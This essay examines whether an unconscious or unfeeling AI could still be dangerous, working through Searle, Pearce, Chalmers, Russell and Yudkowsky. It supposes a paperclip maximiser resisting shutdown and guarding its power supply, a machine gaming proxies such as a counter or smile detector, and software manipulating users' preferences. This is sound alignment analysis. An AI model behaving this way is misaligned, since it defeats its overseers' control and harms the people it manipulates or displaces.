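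In *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014), Ned O'Gorman objects that an artificial heart duplicates a real one only in some respects. It pumps, but it may not skip a beat in terror or grow stronger with exercise. Whether a copy is good enough therefore depends on what we need it for. Whether a machine has feelings may matter a great deal if we want a companion, but to judge whether it might kill us, we need to know what it can do.

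### The Chinese room

Searle's view that a program is not enough for a mind goes back to a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows English but no Chinese sits in a closed room. People outside pass him slips with Chinese writing. He looks up the shapes in a rule book written in English, copies out the characters the rules specify, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand any of the Chinese.

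The man does what a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. Philosophers often describe the man as having the syntax of Chinese (the rules for arranging its symbols) but not its semantics (what the symbols mean).

The "systems reply" holds that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese, and that the man is only one part of it, like the processor in a computer. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. In a letter to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Searle added that bits of paper give the man's brain no new powers. Dennett replied in The New York Review of Books that this misunderstands the systems reply, because nobody claims the larger system gives the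 man any special powers.

Having the man memorise the rules may not help Searle much either. An operating system can run a chess program without being able to play chess itself. By the same reasoning, a man who knows no Chinese might be running a process that understands it, even if the process is in his own head. Searle would say this assumes what the systems reply has to prove. The thought experiment relies on the intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and people who don't share it have little reason to accept the conclusion.

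Who is right hardly matters to the question of danger, though, because Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker would. If the rule book covered contract law, the room could negotiate a contract in Chinese and cost the other side a great deal of money. So even if Searle's argument succeeds, it shows that something can be very capable without understanding, which Bostrom's critics need to deny.

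### Does computation depend on an observer?

Searle later decided that he had conceded too much in the Chinese room argument. Preston explains in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence* that Searle had assumed computers really do follow rules for symbols. By 1992, Searle thought that even this depended on an observer. A computer contains only electrical states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that molecules, solar systems and beer cans are all digital computers in a trivial sense, because people can describe them in the same way. The second step of the 2014 argument comes from this later work.

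Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that some things depend on both the world and the observer. Whether something is food, for example, depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, though sand is never food. Floridi thinks the information in a train timetable similarly depends on both the right kind of message and the right kind of receiver. Searle replied that all information depends on conscious minds, whether it exists in their thoughts or in books and computers they interpret.

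Preston thinks "observer-relative" is the wrong term, because a laptop doesn't stop computing when its owner leaves the room. He also rejects the idea that a feature must either belong to physics or depend on people. Pumping blood is a biological function, not a property that physicists study, yet hearts did it before anyone knew what they were for.

But Preston thinks Searle was partly right. A computer's designers have to decide which electrical state will count as 0 and which as 1, and they could have chosen the reverse. Being a computer therefore depends on somebody's past decision, much as being a banknote depends on a central bank's. Once someone has made that decision, the thing objectively is or isn't a computer, whatever anyone now thinks.

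Preston's version of the point does not make a computer any safer. Suppose an engineer swaps the labels 0 and 1 throughout a paperclip factory's control system without touching the machinery. The description of the computation changes completely, but the factory makes as many paperclips as before. Searle says that the changes in electrical state are observer-independent, and these changes start the motors.

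The beer can is also a poor comparison. To describe a beer can as playing chess, someone would have to work out the moves first and then match them to whatever the can's molecules happened to do, so the description wouldn't help predict the next move. An interpretation of a chess computer, however, keeps working for games that nobody has played before. Code-breakers rely on the similar fact that a long coded message usually has only one reading that makes sense, even though a short string of symbols can mean almost anything.

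### Why Searle thought motives were different

Searle conceded that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes. In a passage Hibbard quotes, he says that if a computer can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, nobody need care that it is unconscious. But he thought that people who fear a malicious superintelligence imagine it acting on its own beliefs and desires, and he held that the machine has none.

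Searle's theory of explanation also supports this. According to *Consciousness and Language*, a review of one of his books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he held that a causal explanation must refer to real features of the world. He thought a state can cause something as a mental state only if it is conscious or could become conscious. If a computer's "desire" exists only in an observer's interpretation, it cannot explain why the computer killed someone.

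Even if all of this is right and the machine's desires can't explain the killing, it can still happen. Searle accepts that the electrical states the observer interprets as a desire are real, and those states can cause the death.

Searle's treatment of chess has the same problem. He denied that Deep Blue literally played chess against Garry Kasparov, because he thought a player has to be conscious of things such as a threat to the queen. Perhaps "play" does require that, but Kasparov still lost the match.

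### Danger without malice

The fifth step of the argument is about malice, which the paperclip maximiser does not have. The premise that computers cannot be malicious implies only that no computer will kill us out of malice. A computer might still kill us without malice, just as people can drown in a flood even though rivers have no motives.

Searle's claim that computers have no desires at all, even for paperclips, is broader than his claim about malice, but it does not show that the simple paperclip machine Yudkowsky described to Pearce is harmless. That machine needs only predictions and a rule for comparing them, so Searle would have to show that an unconscious computer could not choose plans this way. He never argues that, and his concession about chess suggests he would have trouble doing so, because a chess program also compares the predicted results of different moves.

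He also found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they could recognise. This concession weakens his conclusion even more, because a robot needs no more consciousness to follow an instruction its programmer wrote by mistake than to follow one the programmer intended. The programmers in the paperclip story make this kind of mistake.

MIRI gives a real example of such a mistake on a smaller scale. In 2012, faulty code in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American financial firm, made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the company $440 million. We can explain the loss without supposing that the software wanted to ruin its owners. The case shows that unconscious software can do serious unintended damage, but not that it could outwit people trying to stop it.

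MIRI also points out that Bostrom had anticipated Searle's objection in a note to his book, and complains that Searle's review does not mention this. In the note, Bostrom declined to assume that a superintelligence would have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. He believed that a machine could have it, but considered the matter irrelevant to the book.

Hibbard thinks the danger lies in a machine's behaviour. He quotes Searle's remark that inner processes are what matter, and that if they are wrong the resulting behaviour is irrelevant, and says this is backwards. That is a little unfair to Searle, who was discussing how to build an artificial brain, where the inner processes may well matter most. But Hibbard is right that they are not a good measure of danger. One of his examples is a computer that seeks approval and learns to get it by changing the people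 who give it. He also expects people to use superintelligent machines to compete with each other, and to be careless about the risks because they want to win.

The philosopher David Chalmers dealt with Searle's kind of objection in *The Singularity* (2010), four years before the review. He argues that if machines become better than people at designing machines, they may design much more intelligent ones. He disagrees with Searle about minds, because he thinks a system with the same internal computational structure as a person would also have the important inner aspects of a mind. But his argument does not depend on this, because he stipulates that "intelligence" refers to behaviour and dispositions to behave. In his view, systems that produced apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

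This does not refute Searle's claim about what intelligence is, and Chalmers doesn't say that it does. It shows that people can state the prediction without the disputed word. An opponent could still say that nothing unconscious will ever produce such outputs, but Searle can't easily say so, because he has admitted that a computer program could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. The mathematician Olle Häggström notes this admission in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, which grants the Chinese room argument and asks what would follow.

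Häggström calls the parts of an unconscious program that function as desires "z-desires", with the z standing for "zombie". A person can form a desire to wipe out humanity, so a program that duplicated the person's behaviour could form a z-desire to do the same, and acting on it would do as much harm as acting on a conscious desire.

Russell makes a similar point in *Human Compatible*, where he argues that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters." He asks the reader to imagine inspecting a program's code and predicting from it that the program, when run, will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to beat its opponent. Russell says that learning the program will also be conscious should not change this prediction at all, because the reader based it on the code.

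The example also works in reverse. If you first believed that the program was conscious and then learned that it was not, you would have no reason to relax. But Russell assumes that the code already describes a machine capable of destroying humanity. He therefore shows that consciousness is irrelevant to the prediction once we know what the machine will do, but leaves open whether anyone could write such a program without making it conscious. He adds that no behaviour requires consciousness, which is a surprisingly confident claim, since he says in the same paragraph that we know nothing about consciousness.

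### What makes a goal the machine's own?

Much of what survives of Searle's argument is a claim about how to use words. Perhaps "intelligence" and "motive" should apply only to conscious beings. In an interview with Almond (2009), Searle said that whether a computer can think depends on what one means by the words, and that in one sense people are thinking computers. If we adopt his usage, we will need other words for what a paperclip maximiser does when it compares plans and resists being switched off, but we will have just as much reason to worry about the machine.

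The choice of words does matter for some purposes. It would make little sense to blame or punish a machine that had no real motives, and if it felt nothing, switching it off would not harm it the way killing harms an animal.

Searle's work also raises a harder question about what makes a goal belong to a machine and not just to the person describing it. Describing a beer can as having the goal of staying on the table seems silly, because the can does nothing to get back when someone knocks it off. But if a machine found a new steel supplier when the old one closed, and started a generator when the power failed, "It is trying to make paperclips" would be a good guide to what it did next, even in situations its designers had never considered.

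More than one description may still fit everything the machine has done so far. It might be maximising paperclips, or it might be maximising the number on the factory's paperclip counter. These descriptions imply different behaviour if the machine gets the chance to tamper with the counter, and what it would do then is a fact about the machine, not about its observers. If two descriptions agreed about every possible situation, there might be no fact about which was the real goal, but that would not matter for predicting harm.

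A goal can also fail to be a machine's own because someone else put it there. Russell partly agrees with Searle on this. He writes in *Human Compatible* that machines have "no objectives of their own", and he thinks the danger comes from the objectives people give them. His example is software that selects what people see on social media. Its designers program it to maximise clicks, and Russell argues that it does so partly by changing users' preferences, because people with more extreme views are easier to predict.

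Häggström describes a chess program that plays many games against itself and adjusts its own settings. It might come to favour putting both rooks on the same file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. The example shows that a program can acquire new instrumental goals, but its final goal of winning still comes from its designers. So it does not show that a machine could acquire a new final goal by itself, which is closer to what Searle had in mind when he denied that computers could set out "on their own" to destroy us. The paperclip maximiser doesn't need a new final goal to be dangerous, because its makers have already given it a dangerous one.

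## Pearce's case that full intelligence requires feeling

Searle granted that an unconscious computer might duplicate everything a person outwardly does. David Pearce disagrees, because he thinks a machine without feelings would be ignorant of part of the natural world, and that this would limit what it could do. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) gives two arguments that are easy to confuse, though either could succeed if the other failed. The first is a physical hypothesis about how brains produce unified experience, which implies that ordinary digital computers never will. The second is that a mind that has never felt pleasure or pain does not know what they are, and so cannot be fully intelligent.

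### The binding problem

When you watch a cat jump off a wall, separate groups of cells in your brain respond to its edges, its colour and its movement. No single place in the brain puts the results together, yet you see one moving cat, along with the wall and everything else in view. Explaining how this happens is the binding problem. Brain damage can disrupt binding. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia cannot see motion. In the interview *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience* (Vinding and Pearce, 2021), Pearce expects that a person who lost binding completely would soon starve or get eaten, however much information the brain went on processing.

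A computer can do part of this job by recording that a brown patch and a moving outline belong to the same object, and using this to follow a cat across a garden. But Pearce is puzzled by why there is a single experience of the cat. He says it would be astonishing if the whole population of China became one mind by holding hands, and he sees no reason why 80 billion or so nerve cells, each wrapped in its own membrane, should form one either. Even if every cell had a speck of experience, the separate specks would not add up to a mind.

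Vinding reduces Pearce's solution to four steps, and Pearce accepts the summary:

1. Our experience is unified. We see a whole scene at once.
2. The mind is not something over and above the physical world, so an experience must be identical with some physical state.
3. That physical state must therefore be unified in the way the experience is.
4. Only a quantum-coherent state is unified in that way.

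In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states that counts as one state rather than a collection of parts. In a digital computer, each bit must be definitely a 0 or a 1, and a program would crash if the bits combined in this way. Pearce concludes that no digital computer will ever have a unified experience, however fast it is and whatever software it runs. He thinks quantum computers might have experiences of some kind, but he would be surprised if these included pain or pleasure, which he suspects depend on the chemistry of carbon and liquid water.

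A functionalist would object to the third step, arguing that the unity of an experience lies in how the brain organises and uses information, so it need not match any undivided physical thing. A committee, for example, can reach one decision although no single object is the decision. Pearce would reply that the committee is unified only in our description of it, whereas an experience is unified whether or not anyone describes it. Vinding points out that someone could also accept the first three steps and remain undecided about the fourth.

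The usual objection to the fourth step is that brains are too warm. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that heat would destroy any large superposition in the brain within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The time between firings of a nerve cell that fires 200 times a second is 50 billion times longer. Pearce accepts that the superpositions would be this brief or briefer. He suggests that experience is a very fast series of them, and that we don't notice the separate states, just as we don't notice the separate frames of a film. He hasn't worked out why the series should form an orderly picture of a cat rather than noise. He hopes that someone will find an explanation in "quantum Darwinism", a theory of how stable, ordinary-looking patterns emerge from quantum states.

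Pearce proposes a test based on matter-wave interferometry, in which physicists put a molecule into a superposition of different paths and look for the resulting interference pattern. He would like an instrument sensitive enough to do something similar with the nerve cells in a brain, on timescales of less than a millionth of a billionth of a second. He predicts that the cells that respond to the cat's edges, colour and movement will produce an interference pattern whose structure matches the experience of seeing the cat. Finding only noise would refute his idea. Few theories of consciousness make such a definite prediction, but nobody can build the instrument yet. Pearce calls his idea "a hypothesis, no more" and is not especially optimistic about getting a result soon.

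Even a positive result would be evidence about experience, not ability. Pearce links the two by arguing that binding gives animals a huge practical advantage. In 2012 he wrote that finding one's way around a hostile environment would keep the fastest ordinary supercomputer busy until Doomsday, and he compared a clumsy walking robot with the far more agile bumblebee. The comparison was reasonable then, and insects still do a remarkable amount with a tiny brain. But driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic using ordinary digital chips. Pearce might call their software a workaround for the lack of real binding, but then a dangerous machine could use workarounds too.

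### Pain as a fact about the world

Pearce's argument about knowledge would survive even if the interferometer found only noise. It rests on his idea of full-spectrum superintelligence, for which he lists six requirements. Such a mind would have to bind features into objects, be a unified self, understand other minds from their own perspective, distinguish what matters from what is trivial, and explore many different kinds of consciousness. It would also need the mathematical and verbal skills that IQ tests measure. Pearce thinks that these skills are the only item on the list that faster computers have clearly improved. (He calls this kind of intelligence "autistic", which is unfair to autistic people, who have feelings and a sense of self like anyone else.)

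He then argues that experiences are part of nature. If your toothache is identical with a state of your brain, then how it feels is as much an objective fact as the mass of an electron. A mind that could never learn such facts would be missing something fundamental. Pearce compares it to an inventor who keeps trying to build a perpetual motion machine because he doesn't understand the second law of thermodynamics. The inventor would stop if he understood the law, and Pearce thinks a paperclip maximiser would stop too if it understood agony.

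This last step needs another premise, that the badness of agony is part of what agony is. Pearce finds it meaningless to say "I am in unbearable agony and my agony doesn't matter." He infers that a machine that regards your agony as unimportant is mistaken about it, just as it would be mistaken about your leg if it thought the leg was made of wood.

The machine might not notice that it was missing anything. Pearce imagines a tribe of highly rational people who have all been blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that makes him see, and he tries to tell the others how important sight is. They have no concepts for what he is describing, so he sounds mad to them. People born blind do not sense constant darkness, and Pearce suspects that all of us are similarly unaware of countless kinds of experience we have never had.

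### What Mary learns

Philosophers have argued about a similar case since Frank Jackson published "Epiphenomenal Qualia" in 1982. Jackson imagined a brilliant scientist called Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they look at a ripe tomato and say "red". One day she leaves the room and sees a tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would then learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical, though he later changed his mind.

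An unfeeling superintelligence would know about pain what Mary knows about red before her release. What it lacked would depend on what Mary learns when she first sees red.

Jackson originally answered that Mary learns a new fact. This fits Pearce's claim that we can apparently know all the third-person facts about a bat and still not know what it is like to be one. But Jackson also thought that the felt quality of an experience is epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the physical world. In that case, Mary's new fact could not improve her predictions. She already knew what people would do and say when they saw a tomato, including how they would struggle to describe the colour.

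David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains an ability rather than a fact. She can now imagine red, remember it and recognise it by sight. Someone who has read everything about bicycles gains a similar ability when they learn to ride one. On this view, a machine that had never been in pain would be unable to imagine pain but could still know every truth about it. Whether that would handicap the machine depends on what people use their imaginations for and whether the machine could do the same things another way.

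Other philosophers, including Brian Loar, say that Mary comes to grasp a fact she already knew through a new concept. A woman may know all about the novelist Mark Twain and still be surprised to learn that he is her neighbour Mr Clemens. In the same way, Mary knew all about a certain brain state from her textbooks, and now she can also think of it as "this", the experience she is having. On this view, the machine would have only the textbook concept, but it would be a concept of the same brain state.

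Daniel Dennett rejected the intuition behind the story. He thought that if Mary really knew every physical fact, which is far more than we can imagine anyone knowing, the tomato would not surprise her. If someone tried to trick her with a blue banana, she would notice at once.

Pearce rejects Jackson's view that feelings have no effects, arguing that they must have some because they cause us to talk about them. But he also believes that the equations of physics describe everything that happens, and that feelings are what some of the things described by the equations are like in themselves. A scientist with the complete equations could then predict everything anyone will ever say about pain without having felt any. Pearce more or less admits this, but objects that it would be impractical, because predicting a person atom by atom would take longer than the age of the universe. The question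 for superintelligence is therefore whether a machine could predict people well without either sharing their feelings or tracking all their atoms.

Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist born without any colour vision, was in a position a little like Mary's. He wrote that his thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour did not help him understand what colours were really like, but he was still able to do research on vision.

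### The argument on LessWrong

Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about this on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded, in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013) by Luke Muehlhauser and a user called crazy88. The article's example of a rational person was Jane, a woman deciding what to eat. Pearce, who collected his side of the discussion in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), objected that Jane is not rational. He argued that the cow's desire not to have its throat cut is much stronger than Jane's desire for a burger, and that Jane gives her own desire more weight only because it is the one she can feel.

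Pearce also said that scientists could in principle create a human paperclip enthusiast by connecting a man's thoughts of paperclips to the pleasure centres of his brain. If they then cut the connection, he would feel nothing for paperclips. An intelligent enthusiast who learned some neuroscience would realise that paperclips had never been valuable in themselves and that all their appeal came from pleasure. Agony is different, Pearce argued, because its badness does not come from anything else.

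Yudkowsky answered that a fact could move every possible mind only if, at some stage, it took control of the mind's actions, however that mind was built. He added that he meant a different kind of machine, the expected paperclip maximiser, which has no pleasure centres to disconnect. Pearce then asked what would happen if such a machine discovered what pleasure and pain are like. He thought the discovery would be earth-shattering and could hardly leave its goals unchanged. He wrote that anyone who is not profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it".

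Another commenter reversed this argument, joking that anyone who does not want to maximise paperclips has not understood how appealing paperclips are. Suppose a conscious machine had an overwhelming feeling that paperclips are wonderful. If nobody can understand a feeling without being moved by it, then Pearce does not understand this machine, because he does not want to make paperclips. But he could surely learn how its feeling worked and predict what it would do. So either it is possible to understand a feeling in some way without being moved by it, or humans are as ignorant of the machine's feelings as it is of theirs.

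Pearce doubted that the machine's feeling was possible, since he could not see how anything could matter to a mind without pleasure or pain. But he accepted that if it existed, humans would be partly ignorant too, and the remedy would be to add a paperclip module to the human brain. He then asked how a mind with both kinds of feeling would choose between them, and admitted that he was floundering.

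He had good reason to, because this is the weakest point in his argument. A marathon runner can be fully aware of how much her legs hurt and keep running, because she wants to finish. Understanding agony from the inside might give a machine some reason to prevent it, but the machine could have a stronger reason to make paperclips. (Pearce's comparison with thermodynamics does not help here. The inventor stops because his machine cannot work, whereas a paperclip factory works perfectly well on a planet full of suffering.)

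Yudkowsky also tried to explain why Pearce's claim is tempting. He suggested that the feeling of happiness contains something like an instruction to the brain to pursue whatever is causing it. We cannot see how the instruction works, so we experience it only as a mysterious pull. When we imagine someone who fully understands happiness, we imagine them feeling the same pull. But a machine could examine the instruction without obeying it, much as a security researcher can study a computer virus without letting it run. It could work out how much people want to be happy, what they would do for it and why philosophers write papers about it, and nothing it later learned about happiness would surprise it.

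This is close to Dennett's view of Mary, and people who think Mary learns something will not accept that the machine has understood everything. Yudkowsky had no proven theory of feelings to offer them. His claim about prediction is much easier to defend, because people who disagree about Mary can still agree on it.

Pearce had a good objection to the idea that happiness is a kind of motivation. He said scientists can separate wanting from enjoying, using some combinations of drugs that produce bliss without desire and others that produce desire without pleasure. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's explanation, but a bigger one for Pearce. If someone can feel perfect bliss and have no urge to do anything, a machine could presumably know what bliss is like and have no urge to create more of it.

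A further objection drew on Yudkowsky's own view that zombies are impossible. To predict a person in pain with great accuracy, a machine might need to run a model organised just like that person. If zombies are impossible, that model would be in pain too, so part of the machine would have feelings. Yudkowsky replied that a program can sometimes predict a process without copying it. For example, a Goodstein sequence can grow to an unimaginable size, but it always ends at zero. A program could find the final value by working through the whole sequence, which might take longer than the universe will last, or it could just print "0".

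He also accepted that a paperclip maximiser would quite likely contain models that suffered, since it would have no reason to avoid creating them. But their suffering would not affect its decisions unless its design connected the two. Another commenter compared such a machine to a rock with "suffering is wrong" painted on it, which does not change direction to avoid hitting someone's head. So a machine might feel nothing itself and still contain a great deal of suffering while it remade the world. Pearce could not easily appeal to the models' suffering, because he thinks a model running on a digital computer would have no unified experience.

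### Would feeling make a machine kinder?

Some people who do not share Pearce's theory of consciousness still think it would be safer to build machines that feel. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano argued in The Wall Street Journal in 2023 that AI systems without consciousness will be sociopaths. He thinks consciousness helps people recognise one another as beings with minds, which makes empathy and cooperation possible, so a powerful machine without consciousness would lack something that restrains most of us.

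*What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 essay on Oxford University Press's blog, makes a more limited claim. It argues that a machine can reliably benefit creatures like us only if it understands first-hand what it is like to have goals that others can thwart and experiences that can be distressing. But it accepts that a "myopic machine" could be extremely good at achieving its goals without this understanding, so a superintelligence could be dangerous without feeling anything.

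Human history makes it hard to believe that knowing what pain feels like is enough to stop people from killing. Pearce himself says that men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, and he considers human nature a greater threat than rogue software.

Psychopaths are an even more direct counterexample, which a commenter on LessWrong raised with Pearce. They can be very good at reading other people's feelings, and they use this skill to charm and exploit them. Pearce replied that psychopaths have a profound cognitive deficit. Each of us seems to be at the centre of the universe because we see everything from our own perspective. Most people realise, at least some of the time, that this is an illusion, but psychopaths do not. When pressed, Pearce conceded that psychopaths can often predict other people's behaviour better than those people can themselves, and can know perfectly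 well that their victims suffer. But he argued that they do not represent their victims' suffering as they represent their own, and that if they did, hurting their victims would be like hurting themselves.

Mirror-touch synaesthesia is a real condition a little like this. People who have it may feel a stab of pain when they see someone else get hurt. Pearce says such people could not run a slaughterhouse or a death camp, and imagines a superintelligence with a much more powerful version of the condition.

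Pearce may be right about the death camp, but the psychopath probably isn't making a mistake about the world. A psychopath can know that he is one of eight billion people and that none of them is at the centre of anything. He just cares more about himself. We could call this a cognitive deficit, but it evidently does not prevent him from planning, lying or predicting what his victims will do, and these are the abilities that would make a superintelligence dangerous. Mirror-touch synaesthesia might well make a person gentler, but it would do so by making them feel other people's pain, and a mind could have feelings of its own without feeling anyone else's. Even someone with the condition could end the discomfort by looking away.

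Pearce's own superintelligence would not necessarily be safe for people either, and they might not find it much better than one that turned them into paperclips. He compares the phrase "human-friendly superintelligence" to "Aryan-friendly superintelligence", because he thinks an impartial mind would care about all creatures that can suffer and might not want meat-eating humans around in their present form. He thinks it might even convert all the matter it could reach, including us, into "utilitronium", a hypothetical substance designed to feel as much bliss as possible.

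Pearce also concedes that someone might program an unfeeling zombie robot to turn the world's matter into pure bliss or pure misery without understanding the significance of what it was doing. He calls this a "notional risk" and would not call the robot a full-spectrum superintelligence. But he does not show that such a robot is impossible, and it would be just as dangerous to people whether or not it met his definition.

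### What an unfeeling machine would be unable to do

Pearce still thinks such a robot would fail, because someone who disliked it could switch it off at the mains. To prevent this, he argues, it would have to watch people everywhere and persuade them, in real time, to protect its power supply. That would require predicting their behaviour, and he thinks the calculations would be impossibly long. Human behaviour is also chaotic, so tiny differences can have large effects, and people who hear a prediction about themselves can decide to prove it wrong.

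These last two difficulties would affect a machine with feelings just as much. Even a very sensitive person cannot say what the stock market will do next year. An unfeeling machine could predict people from patterns in what they say and do, without having to model their atoms. A fraudster does this when he sends the same email to a million strangers, knowing roughly how many will reply. Pearce accepts that simple regularities are enough to predict that Fred will walk to the bus stop again today, and that statistics can help to predict how crowds behave. He gives no good reason why a machine with far more data could not also infer Fred's fears and loyalties.

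Feelings do give people a useful shortcut. To guess how a friend will take some bad news, you can imagine hearing it yourself, and you will often be right even if you have never seen the friend in that situation. An unfeeling machine would need another method, such as learning from the enormous number of accounts people have written of receiving bad news. Its method might be slower to learn or less reliable in unusual cases, but people's shortcut also fails sometimes, especially with people very unlike them.

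An unfeeling machine would be at the clearest disadvantage in studying consciousness. Vinding points out that it could not report what any experience was like, because it would have none. If a chemist invented a drug that caused a new kind of feeling, the machine could not learn what the feeling was like by taking the drug. It would have to give the drug to volunteers and ask them, as most human researchers would also do.

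## Whether a superintelligence would misread its own goal

A machine that questioned volunteers about a new drug would have to understand their answers. In many stories about AI disasters, the machine seems to lack even this much understanding. Its makers ask it to make people happy, and it does something horrible that fits the instruction. Critics reply that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would know what the instruction meant. Yudkowsky, who told some of the best-known stories, agrees but doesn't find this reassuring.

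### A goal with no understanding behind it

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump. Like the time machine in his later example with Soares, it resets time until events turn out as specified. Suppose your elderly mother is in a burning building and you can't go in after her because you are in a wheelchair. The device doesn't understand English, so you show it her photograph and set it to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, away from the centre of the building.

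If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The device also has a regret button and avoids futures in which you press it. This doesn't help, because a burning beam crushes you before you can reach the button.

The Outcome Pump didn't misunderstand you, because it doesn't understand anything. Your mother's distance from the building is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what you want. The two normally go together because firefighters don't use explosions to rescue people. But they can diverge when something pursues the proxy hard and considers futures you wouldn't have thought to forbid. Yudkowsky asks whether the rescue would still be worthwhile if the family dog died, or if your mother had only eighteen months to live. He concludes that a wish is safe only if it includes everything you would use to judge the result.

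### Tiny smiling faces

Yudkowsky's most famous example began as a criticism of Hibbard, who had suggested in 2001 that superintelligent machines should be built to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. In passages that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky imagines programmers training a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. They then build a superintelligence that tries to produce whatever the network classifies as smiling. He suggests it might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

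An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the network scores everything from 0 to 1, and the machine's goal is to get the highest total score it can from a million units of resources. Keeping one person happy takes 1,000 units, because people need food, homes and friends. A life-size artificial face with no person behind it takes 10, and a molecular face takes a thousandth of a unit.

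| What the machine makes | Score for each | Cost of each | Number it can afford | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy people | 0.98 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 |
| Life-size artificial faces | 0.98 | 10 | 100,000 | 98,000 |
| Molecular faces | 0.90 | 0.001 | 1,000,000,000 | 900,000,000 |

The network gives a happy person a higher score than a molecular face, but molecular faces take so few resources to make that the machine would get a much higher total score by making them instead. The programmers could show the network some molecular faces and teach it to give them low scores. But a billion of them would still outscore the happy people unless each one scored less than about a millionth. Even if the programmers managed that, the machine would switch to the life-size artificial faces. Yudkowsky similarly argued that excluding every tiny face would only lead the machine to make as many smiling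 human faces as it could.

The problem might not show up while the machine was weak. If it couldn't build molecular faces, the best way to get smiles might be to tell good jokes and cure diseases. Its makers would see it making people happy and say that happiness was its goal.

Calling the machine's goal "happiness" would apply a human word to a goal that does not contain the human concept. The network that scores outcomes counts molecules arranged into a face as happy, which no person would do. Other parts of the machine might contain the human concept. The machine could write an essay explaining why molecules cannot be happy and still make more of these faces, because the part that writes the essay does not choose the plan.

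### When the machine's picture of the world changes

Even a goal that was clear at the start can become unclear as a machine learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents whose goals refer to things in their ontology, or model of what the world contains. If such an agent replaces its model with a better one, its goal may no longer be well defined, and it has to fix this before it can make plans. *Ontological crisis*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, compares this to a believer whose whole aim in life was to do God's will, and who loses faith in God and has to work out what to aim for instead.

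Suppose the machine in the paperclip factory starts with a model that lists objects by type, and its goal is to increase the number of objects listed as "paperclip". It then learns physics and adopts a model that contains only atoms, with nothing labeled "paperclip".

The machine could try to translate. If U is its old scoring rule and φ matches each state x of the new model to a state of the old one, the new scoring rule is

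$$U'(x) = U(\varphi(x))$$

The superintelligence can find the right translation by comparing what its actions do in each model. In the old model, running the wire-bending machine once adds one paperclip. In the new model, the same action moves about 10²² iron atoms into a looped shape. The superintelligence can therefore treat that shape as a paperclip and keep pursuing its goal.

This works for the paperclips the factory already makes, but not necessarily for a loop of a thousand atoms, which is too small to hold paper. The old model contained nothing so small, so two translations could classify every paperclip the factory has ever made the same way and still differ on this loop. A person would probably decide by thinking about what paperclips are for. The machine's goal didn't include that purpose, and if its translation counted the tiny loops as paperclips, the machine would make them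 instead of ordinary ones because they use so little iron.

A machine could avoid this problem if it stated its beliefs and its goal in the same basic terms and never gave those terms up. It would have to describe each new discovery in the old vocabulary, perhaps clumsily, but its goal would stay the same. A crisis could also make a machine harmless. One possibility mentioned on LessWrong is that the machine would lose all ability to make sense of the world.

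Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, draws a more hopeful conclusion. Pioneering science keeps changing our picture of the world, so he thinks any machine capable of it would have to be open to changes in its values and could not stay devoted to paperclips for long. But a machine could be willing to reinterpret its old goal to fit a new picture of the world while still trying to preserve that goal, much as a court applies an old law to a new technology. Whether thinking about a goal would make a machine abandon it is a separate question.

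Conitzer points out that human concepts could run into similar trouble. He expects a superintelligence to have options that people could never have dreamed of, and to which our concepts are "an awkward fit at best". He can't give direct examples of options no one can imagine, but ventilators raised a similar problem on a smaller scale. Before ventilators, people rarely had to ask whether someone with a beating heart and no brain activity was dead. A machine that shared their concept of death could not have used it to find the answer, because the concept did not yet cover such cases.

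### Hibbard's objection

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) dismissed the smiling faces example as absurd. He said it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face, a difference even simple neural networks could learn. In an email to Yudkowsky, he added that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recognition system more accurate than any person. He had in any case moved on from his original idea. In a further email, he complained that Yudkowsky was only choosing examples that "fail trivially" rather than demonstrating a general problem.

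Hibbard was right that engineers could deal with this particular mistake, for example by including molecular faces in the training examples. But a system can be very accurate on the faces it normally processes and still be easy to exploit. A recognition system at an airport processes travellers' ordinary faces, whereas the one in Yudkowsky's story has to classify whatever a superintelligence has designed to get a high score. Even if it detected human smiles flawlessly, it would not be detecting happiness.

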